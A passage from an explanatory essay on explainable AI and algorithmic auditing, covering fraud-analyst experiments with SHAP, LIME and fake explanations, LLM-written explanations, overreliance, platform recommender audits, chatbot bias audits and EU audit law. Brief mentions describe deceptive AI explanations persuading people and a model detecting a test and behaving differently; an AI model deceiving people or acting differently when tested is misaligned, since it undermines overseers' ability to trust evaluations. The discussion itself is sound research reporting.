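| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
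| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster per payment. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so about 22 of those seconds come from the drop in escalations. Explanations didn't help, and the fake ones did about as well as the real ones. None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant under any of the cost estimates the researchers tried, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment.

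The analysts noticed the fake explanations and rated the quality of the information much lower, but their decisions barely changed. Real explanations made them more confident without improving the results. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME. Lost revenue was highest in the LIME arm.

These results are weaker evidence of harm than they may appear. Each arm had 500 payments and a fraud rate of 15%, or about 75 frauds, so the gap between catching 49.3% and 38.4% of them is about eight cases. The analysts also saw the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the fakes last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have got better at ignoring explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, while another had carefully checked each one. The experiment included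 all three of the merchant's analysts, but the results might have been different with other analysts.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because accuracy depends on the share of fraud in the sample. If the analysts in the 2021 experiment had caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of honest payments in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 80% with LIME, 79% with SHAP, 78% with TreeInterpreter, 77% with the payment details only and 72% with the score alone. Working without the model would have ranked fourth instead of first.

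The analysts might have behaved differently in their normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who are used to a low fraud rate may do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. In the 2021 experiment the analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the payments, which would be reasonable in their normal work but guaranteed that they would miss many frauds in that sample. They also had to approve or refuse every payment, however doubtful.

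The fraud rate can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments. When they saw only the score, the analysts caught 25% of frauds in one experiment and 49% in the other, and changing the mix of payments doesn't remove that gap. The 2021 figure comes from only 200 payments, so chance may have contributed.

The two experiments' results differ more on the score than on explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't. Neither experiment is good evidence that these analysts decide better with an explanation than with the score alone.

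### Explanations written by language models

The analysts in both experiments had to interpret lists of features. Banks can now have an LLM turn such a list into a paragraph. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen money. A model scores customers using 280 features, SHAP divides each score among them, and an LLM writes a short text about the ten largest shares. The analyst reads that incoming money has suddenly risen above the account's usual level, rather than a coded feature name followed by "+0.34".

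The bank's three analysts preferred these texts to SHAP charts and found them less tiring to read, which matters to people who review alerts all day. The bank didn't test whether the texts improved their decisions. The paper also reports that 89% of alerts turned out to be real mules, up from 61%, but this compares the new model with the bank's old rules. No group of analysts used the new model without the texts. The 89% figure also depends on the analysts' own verdicts, so a persuasive but mistaken text could raise it.

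The texts do contain mistakes. Evaluators compared three LLMs on 20 alerts, and the one the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluation didn't cover innocent customers, for whom a plausible but false reason would do the most harm.

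*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes stricter checks for money-laundering alerts. The LLM must cite a record for each main claim, and the system then alters an important fact to see whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations but only 0.76 on the altered-fact test. A text can therefore cite records correctly and still give reasons that don't match the recommendation.

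A larger experiment did measure decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

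The reasons had no detectable effect on accuracy, whatever their style. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with neutral reasons, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it would explain why people relied more on the AI without getting more answers right.

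For chatbots, an "explanation" is often a link to a source. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested three additions to chatbot answers: supporting passages, links between individual statements and their sources, and a note of relevant points the answer had left out. Users' trust didn't always match the quality of the answer, and some users ignored the additions when they felt they already knew the topic. Source links don't explain why the model wrote what it did, but they may be more useful to the person with the two medicines than the model's explanation of its own answer, because that person can open the source and check the claim.

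### Overreliance and empty explanations

Researchers use the term "overreliance" for following an AI system when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce overreliance by exposing faulty reasoning, or increase it by making a wrong answer seem carefully considered. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted more incorrect recommendations when these came with explanations, and the combined performance of person and AI didn't improve.

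*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. People who had an AI prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who had only the prediction by 0.09. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would beat a random person with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

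Even that may be too high. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, so these results are separate from the fraud study's and consistent with them.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The estimate for counterfactuals was close to zero (−0.02). This is weak evidence against counterfactuals, because Wachter and colleagues proposed them mainly for people affected by a decision, whereas these experiments measured how well people classified cases.

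Explanations can also work under some conditions even when their average effect is near zero. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies using a harder standard, whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but were never told the right answers, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range included zero.

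People probably need to see when the AI was wrong before they can learn which explanations to distrust. The merchant's fraud analysts said they normally got feedback on their mistakes, but the experiment gave them none. Still, none of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, and most of this research has the same problem. The typical study in the reanalysis was one session of about 30 decisions.

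Explanations may help more when people can choose which cases to leave to the AI. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts could hand over any prediction task to an AI. Those who first saw explanations of how it made its predictions became better at judging their own accuracy, and this led them to delegate more often.

Some explanations affect people even when they contain no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. The reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real one when they had only a few pages, but no better than giving no reason when they had many.

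Researchers who test AI systems now use such empty, or "placebic", explanations as a control. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebic explanations made people agree with a classifier much more often than no explanation did. In another, they increased trust only if people believed a human had written them. An earlier chess-puzzle experiment by the same researchers shows that content can matter, since people did significantly better on tests when they got informative explanations than when they got empty ones.

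A questionnaire about trust can't show whether an explanation is informative. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that people reported more trust in a system when it explained itself through rules, pictures or ordinary language, but an empty explanation might have had the same effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that dishonest systems persuaded people more than honest ones when both gave reasons.

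Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar control with LLMs in place of human readers. Texts explaining an electricity forecast raised the LLMs' stated confidence but not their accuracy, and the increase came from the presence of a text rather than its content. The texts also made the LLMs worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. These results are weak evidence about people, but they are more relevant to companies that use one LLM to check another's work.

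### "Why am I seeing this?"

Many people have seen a notice explaining why they were shown an advert, though most never see a SHAP chart. Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014. The notice lists choices the advertiser made, such as an age group, an interest or a location. Since 2023 it has also listed some of the user's activity, which machine-learning models select.

Researchers can check whether a notice lists all of an advertiser's choices, because an advertiser knows whom it asked to reach. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou and colleagues bought adverts aimed at volunteers and compared the notices with the targeting they had chosen. The notices named at most one of the attributes they had used, so a volunteer could read a true reason and still not know most of the targeting. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) examined the notices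 again after Facebook had started using AI for more of the targeting. It collected adverts and notices from users, concentrating on parenting and weight control. Most notices on local adverts didn't mention location.

The list of user activity is harder to check because Facebook's models determine what goes on it, and nobody outside the company has a correct list to compare it with. The notice therefore explains one black box with the output of another. Recommended posts and videos pose the same problem. On X, for example, a post's rank depends on dozens of predicted probabilities, and a notice such as "because you follow football accounts" would leave out nearly all of them. It isn't obvious how much such a notice would have to include to be complete.

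Users do want to know why they see a recommendation, at least when it surprises them. In *FAIRY* (2019), 40 people on two platforms reported 2,410 items that were in their feeds for no reason obvious to them, or about one per person per day over two months. The Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) asked for short explanations without technical language. Some already had theories. One believed that most phone apps sell their users' data to Facebook. A short, incomplete notice could correct a belief like that, or strengthen it by including a reason that sounds familiar.

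None of these studies examined cardholders whose payments fail. The fraud experiments measured how analysts performed and what the merchant lost, and the larger studies used volunteers who had nothing at stake in the cases they judged. A bank could tell a random half of its refused customers why their payment failed, for instance that the phone was new, and tell the others only that it had failed. It could then count how many honest customers in each group eventually paid and how many got a wrong decision reversed. It would also have to count the thieves who got through, because they would receive the same explanations.

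## Audits from outside: test accounts, donated data and repeated queries

A bank could run that experiment on its own customers, but outsiders rarely get to change what a company's system does, so they have to record its outputs and count them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain it, as long as independent auditors can get the logs, data and documents they need.

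Researchers who get no logs from the company have to collect their own data. They can run automated test accounts that act as users, ask real users to donate their histories, or send a system the same question many times with one detail changed.

### Test accounts on YouTube

Researchers decide what a test account watches and then record what the platform recommends to it. Even identical accounts get somewhat different videos, so researchers need many accounts to separate the effect of viewing history from chance.

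Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, used 100,000. Each account watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five categories between left and right. To place a video on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), the researchers looked up who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known partisan figures those people followed. If they followed *C* conservatives and *L* liberals, the video's slant is (*C* − *L*) / (*C* + *L*). The researchers then checked what YouTube put on each account's homepage:

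| Account's category | Slant of the videos it watched | Median slant of its homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 to −0.6 | −0.25 |
| Centre-left | −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Centre | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Centre-right | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.6 to 1 | 0.29 |

The homepages leaned the same way as each account's watch history, most strongly for accounts on the right. But for accounts outside the centre, the median recommendation was less partisan than any video the account had watched.

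The accounts then followed the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as autoplay would. Each category made up a fifth of the starting videos. After 20 steps, right-wing videos made up about 27% of what the right-wing accounts were watching, and left-wing videos made up about 26% for the left-wing accounts. The average slant within those categories also moved further from zero, from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left. Haroon and colleagues call this drift radicalisation, though it is small and the slant score measures who shared a video, not how extreme its content is.

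Partisan recommendations don't show that a recommender makes people more partisan, because someone with the same history might have chosen even more partisan videos without its help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an audit around this problem. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American computer users, most of them from people who watched far-right channels, and ran four bots for each history:

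1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three each followed a fixed rule for 60 videos. One always took the top "up next" video, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed a rule watched less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's history. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage until the test ended after 90 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play, "if anything,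 a moderating role".

The people in the panel were using YouTube's recommendations when they built up their histories, so some of what the study counts as their own preference may come from earlier recommendations. The experiment compares a person using YouTube with a bot that follows its recommendations, so it doesn't show what the person would watch on a site with no recommender. The bots also ran in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so the result can't settle whether earlier complaints about radicalisation were right.

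The two audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the table above, a right-wing viewer's recommendations are to the right of a centrist's but closer to the centre than what that viewer already watches.

Some auditors prefer accounts with no history, which show what YouTube offers viewers it has no data on. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran more than 12,000 such sessions during the French presidential campaign of 2022. Each bot opened YouTube's national news section in a fresh browser, watched a random video for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. YouTube's recommendations favoured creators who work mainly on YouTube over press and radio journalism. Among politicians, they gave disproportionate space to the far left and the far right, and autoplay sustained this imbalance.

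Figeac and colleagues call this pattern a structural bias in the recommender. No viewer's history can explain it, but politicians at the extremes may also have posted more videos, or videos that more people watched to the end, and blank accounts can't separate those causes. Haroon and colleagues object to blank accounts for a different reason, that hardly any real viewer has one. They note that in two earlier audits of this type, 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels.

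Results also differ between parts of the same site. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from short videos about the Taiwanese election and the South China Sea, and found that after the first step, recommendations shifted sharply from politics, mostly to entertainment. A claim that "YouTube promotes political extremes" therefore needs a date, a country, a section of the site and a baseline.

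### TikTok in 2024, and an attempt to repeat older audits

TikTok's main feed plays one video after another, which gives viewers less choice. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first played up to 400 videos from either Republican or Democratic channels, then played videos from the feed for six days. The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Differences in likes, views and followers didn't explain the gap.

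In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their work. Only 323 of 567 runs were usable, because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified the account as a bot. The Republican training channels belonged mostly to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded partly to the kind of video watched and not only to party. The analysis also relied on transcripts of spoken words. According to the preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), only 23% of the distinct videos had a transcript, though a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

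The same team had found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023, so its methods don't always produce right-leaning results. On X, audits summarised in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm. None of this establishes that a company intended the skew. Yasir Zaki, one of the TikTok researchers, said in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that they had documented outcomes, not intent. Another, Talal Rahwan, added that they had measured what the accounts saw and couldn't say whether it changed anyone's vote. To measure effects on people, researchers have to randomly change real users' feeds.

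An audit's results can also go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat audits from several years earlier and needed about nine person-months just to get the method working on the current site. They ran accounts in pairs. In some pairs, one account did something extra, such as liking certain videos, and the other did not. In other pairs, both accounts behaved identically, which showed how much two feeds differ by chance.

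The older audit found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Mosnar and colleagues then requested the data TikTok held on their bots, which suggested that TikTok had ignored the bots' likes and follows in some tests. The follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Without the requested data, they might have concluded that the recommender no longer took follows into account. They also found that choosing a different measure of personalisation could reverse a finding, which is a good reason to distrust any audit that reports only one measure.

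### Data donated by users

Test accounts can behave differently from real users. The bots in that repeat watched every video to the end, up to two minutes, but Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of real TikTok histories in which people left most videos unfinished. Data donated by real users avoid this problem. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and volunteers can give that copy to researchers.

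How much data users can donate depends on the company. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared the copies of personal data that companies give users and found that YouTube supplies the whole watch history, TikTok about six months and Instagram two weeks at most. YouTube leaves out the videos a user has liked. A researcher studying how someone's Instagram feed changed over a year would have to ask that person for a new copy every two weeks.

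Most people asked to donate their data also decline. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people who had already answered a survey to donate their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never came back, which leaves at most 14% of the original group. The researchers suspect that privacy worries were the reason. If people are less likely to donate when they have watched things they would rather keep private, the donated data will contain too little of the material that worries regulators.

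Researchers still ask people to donate their data, because public data doesn't show what each person saw. France had large and partly violent protests in autumn 2026, and the authorities considered suspending TikTok. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public videos about the protests. Videos calling for violence never drew more than 0.11% of a day's views. Media organisations posted 1.6% of all the videos but received 56% of the views of videos that showed violence. These totals don't show whether TikTok concentrated the violent videos on a small group of teenagers, so the project is now asking users to donate their watch histories.

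Even a perfect set of browsing histories wouldn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of people's own preferences. Haroon and colleagues summarize a study of more than 300,000 people's browsing, which found that 31.8% of views of extreme YouTube videos came from recommendations beside or after another video, and 8.5% from the homepage. Those figures show how people arrived at the videos, but some of them would have searched for the same videos if YouTube hadn't suggested them. Counterfactual bots help separate the two causes because they combine a real person's history with an experimenter's control over what happens next.

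### Asking a chatbot the same thing again

Auditing a chatbot is easier, because anyone can ask it thousands of questions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published one such audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and rated about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

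A journalist can judge an assistant's answer about the news much more easily than an outsider can judge whether a payment was rightly blocked. But the figures depend on the questions, and the journalists told the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The companies have also replaced the models since, so the 45% figure applies to the products of spring 2025.

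To find out whether a chatbot treats some people worse than others, which a count of errors can't show, researchers send it pairs of questions that differ in one detail, usually a name. *AI Auditing and the Access Question* traces this method to studies such as one from 2004, in which researchers answered real job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls from employers than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

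A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so one pair of answers is not enough to show bias. Suppose that a model recommends seeing a doctor in 60% of its answers, whatever the user's name. Someone who asks once as Emily and once as Lakisha will still get different advice 48% of the time. With 1,000 answers for each name, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points between the two recommendation rates.

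Salinas, Haim and Nyarko ran a test of this kind in *What's in a Name?* (2024), asking GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as what to offer in a car sale. Across 42 versions of the questions, the advice was systematically worse for names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for names common among Black women. Giving the model a relevant number, such as a typical price, removed the gap. Other details about the person had mixed effects and sometimes widened it.

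OpenAI tested its own chatbot in the same year by varying users' names, and reported that fewer than 1% of the resulting differences reflected a harmful stereotype. This is compatible with the Stanford result because OpenAI based its test on the kinds of request its users make and looked for stereotypes in the text, while the Stanford researchers asked for numbers in situations where a small bias costs someone money. Both tests are now old, and somebody would have to repeat them on every new model.

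### Why outsiders rarely audit fraud detection

These audit methods mostly fail with fraud detection. To open a test account at a bank, a researcher needs a real person's identity documents. Criminals make small payments to check stolen cards, so a good fraud model should stop a researcher who makes hundreds of them to see which ones the bank refuses.

The bank's records would contain its mistakes about which blocked payments were honest. Donated data could help, because cardholders know which of their own payments were honest. In the invented bank's audit, 6.1% of honest payments by customers with family abroad failed, compared with 1.0% for everyone else. About 250 payments from each group, all by different people, would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. But volunteers would have to note every refusal, and many couldn't tell whether a fraud check, a spending limit or the shop's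 own rules had caused it. Thieves wouldn't volunteer, so the study could estimate how many honest payments the bank refuses but not how much fraud it stops. Only the bank, or a regulator with access to its records, can measure both.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose that an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions about medicines and finds no dangerous answer. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

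| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

A product with more than a billion users can therefore pass a serious-looking test and still harm a great many of them. One dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but questions written by pharmacists, with the drug names spelled correctly, differ from what frightened people type. The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor makes 3,000 questions by rewording 30, the evidence may be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. The limit applies only to the version tested, and companies change their systems often. A model may also detect signs of a test and respond differently.

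Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial. The auditor presumes that the company complies unless there is strong enough evidence that it doesn't. This protects companies from false accusations, but it also means that almost any company will pass a very small audit. An auditor who reports "no evidence of harm" should therefore also report how much harm the test could have missed.

### How much access an auditor needs

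All the audits above worked from outside. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this isn't enough, and distinguish four kinds of access. The right-hand column applies them to a bank:

| Access | What the auditor gets | At a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | The decision on any invented payment |
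| Grey-box | Some internal information | Some of the model's intermediate values |
| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | All the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built and uses the system | Training data, internal tests, records of complaints |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones might cause trouble, and can easily miss rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, and can retrain a copy slightly to find out whether an ability that seems absent is only dormant. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

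Companies object that such access would expose trade secrets. The paper proposes letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers without being able to copy the parameters, or having them work in a secure room under legal penalties for leaks. Auditors in other industries already have a legal duty not to leak confidential information.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, since it yields concrete evidence about the system itself, and they examine when auditors need more. They point out that a black-box test still works after a company has replaced its model, while an analysis of the parameters has to start again. They accept that a black-box test can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

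For everyday systems, the most useful addition is often outside-the-box access, such as access to the payment records that revealed the invented bank's gap. White-box access matters more when the auditor is looking for a failure too rare to find in any practical number of tests.

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as a home postcode. The simple method is to submit random pairs of cases that differ only in the postcode and see whether the decision ever changes. By the same arithmetic as before, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs to be 95% sure of noticing an effect that appears in one pair in a thousand.

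If the company also returns a counterfactual explanation with each decision, a single query can be enough. When a model compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the first invented bank's does, the nearest case with the opposite decision differs from the original in proportion to the weights. With weights of 3, 4 and 0, the inputs change in the ratio 3 to 4 to 0. If the postcode is the same in both cases, its weight is zero and the model ignores it.

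This works only for models that simple. For a single decision tree, the number of queries can grow with the size of the tree, though in experiments the average was much lower. Another type of explanation, which describes a region where the decision stays the same, does not help in the worst case. The proof also assumes that the company answers honestly and reports the nearest case by that exact measure of distance. A bank that keeps its explanations readable by changing as few facts as possible could leave out the postcode even if the model uses it.

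Honesty is the harder condition to meet, because a company under audit has a reason to mislead the auditor, and the models built to deceive SHAP and LIME showed that it can. For a related reason, Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, doubts that explanation tools that treat the model as a black box can support a high-stakes audit in which the parties' interests conflict. An auditor can guard against some of this by running the suggested counterfactual through the model and by keeping some of the random pairs.

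### Yearly audits and researchers' access in the European Union

Outsiders can't force a company to give them this access unless a law requires it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires it of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but the act doesn't apply to a bank's fraud checks.

Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its recommender creates. Cen and Alur list some of the safeguards: an auditor can't serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services in the year before or after the audit. The company has to publish the report, and if the auditor finds a fault, it must also say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing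 something else. Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to 6% of their yearly worldwide turnover. The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them by large accounting firms.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study data that is already public on a platform. Since 29 October 2025 they can also apply for internal data, such as records of what the recommender showed people. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can store the data securely and will use it to study risks to society in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it says it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

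This could answer questions that test accounts and donations can't, since the platform knows what it showed to everyone, including people who would never volunteer. But an application takes time, and the French TikTok project was asking users for their histories within weeks of the protests. Researchers also still need ways to collect data without the company's help, if only to check what it hands over. Platforms have restricted some of these methods. YouTube's official data service used to let researchers trace its recommendations directly, but according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, it no longer does. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after the 2024 election, which ended the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues early.

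Audits required by law can still be poor. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance because they are inadequate or lack a clear standard. One example is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against goals it sets for itself, so it can choose easy ones.

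The Act's audits are better protected because the law sets the duties and requires an independent auditor. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and a duty to "reduce risks" leaves much more room for argument than a promise to refuse no more than 1% of legitimate payments. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment on time without finding out what its recommender shows to thirteen-year-olds.

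Even a good audit may change little. In 2020 independent lawyers published an 89-page civil rights audit of Facebook, which the company had commissioned under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Their findings were harsh, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on them. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals, but not all.

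## Field experiments that switch a feature on or off

The researchers who audited TikTok could count the partisan videos their accounts received, but they couldn't tell whether such videos change anyone's mind. To measure a system's effect on people, researchers run field experiments, in which they switch a feature on or off for a random half of a group of real users and later compare the two halves. Because the split is random, the halves should be alike in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference. Researchers can run such an experiment without knowing how the model works, and they won't learn that from the results.

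### Autoplay on Netflix

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half turned autoplay off in their account settings, which also turned it off on their televisions and phones. The other half left it on. A browser extension checked that everyone kept to their setting.

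The researchers measured the result without Netflix's help. After 10 to 17 days, the participants used their legal right to request their personal data from Netflix, and gave the researchers the records of what they had watched, when and for how long. The records also covered the six months before the study, so the researchers could compare each group's viewing with its own earlier viewing.

| | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
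|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes less |
| Gap between programmes in a session | About 1 minute | 24 seconds more |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

Both groups watched more Netflix during the study than before, perhaps because taking part made them think about it, but the increase was 21 minutes a day smaller in the group without autoplay. Session length is easier to interpret, since it stayed about the same with autoplay and fell without it. People without autoplay apparently came back to Netflix as often as before but stopped sooner.

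To judge whether chance could explain these differences, Schaffner and colleagues compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length. Those periods overlap heavily. The six months they cover contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the results are less certain than they would be with 164 separate periods.

Before the study, 95% of the participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Most said they didn't like programmes to start automatically, although all had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. One didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to look for the remote. Another had noticed, when reaching for the remote again, that this was the third episode. They answered without knowing the results, so they couldn't weigh the convenience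 of autoplay against the 21 minutes a day.

Brennan Schaffner argued in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* that a five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to reconsider. He may be right, but viewing records don't show whether someone enjoyed or regretted an evening of watching. They also count a programme as watched if the viewer has fallen asleep. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the viewing time that disappeared when autoplay was off may have been time when nobody was awake to watch.

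The experiment was small and short, and it mainly tested autoplay that starts the next episode of a series, which doesn't require a recommender. On YouTube or TikTok, a model chooses what comes next, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, tested the choice of the next video separately from autoplay. They built a site with 1,000 short videos, where 30 students had to click to continue. For two days the list beside each video came from that video's category, and for another two it came from all five categories. Half the students had the mixed lists first. Students typically watched for 18 minutes per session with similar videos and 12 with mixed ones. A recommender can therefore keep people watching without autoplay, though 30 students on a purpose-built site are weak evidence about YouTube.

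### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers usually test how a ranked feed affects people by comparing it with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make this comparison in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. For three months around the 2020 US election, a random group of consenting users had chronological feeds and the rest kept the usual ranking.

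The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in opinions on issues or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

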